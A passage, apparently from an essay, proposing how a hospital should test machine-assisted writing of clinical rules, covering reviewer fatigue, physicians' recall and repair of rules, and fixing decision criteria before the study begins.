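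The work should continue for several weeks, because a reviewer who is careful on the first day may be approving rules without reading them by the twentieth. Afterwards, the physicians would apply the rules to new patients from memory, explain why particular conditions were included, and repair a rule after the guideline changed. They would repeat these tests a month later. A group that wrote the rules more slowly might do much better, and the hospital would then have to decide whether the better understanding justified the extra time.

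Before the study begins, the hospital should write down which results would lead it to drop the machine, the review or the links. Otherwise it can choose whichever measure justifies keeping what it has already bought.
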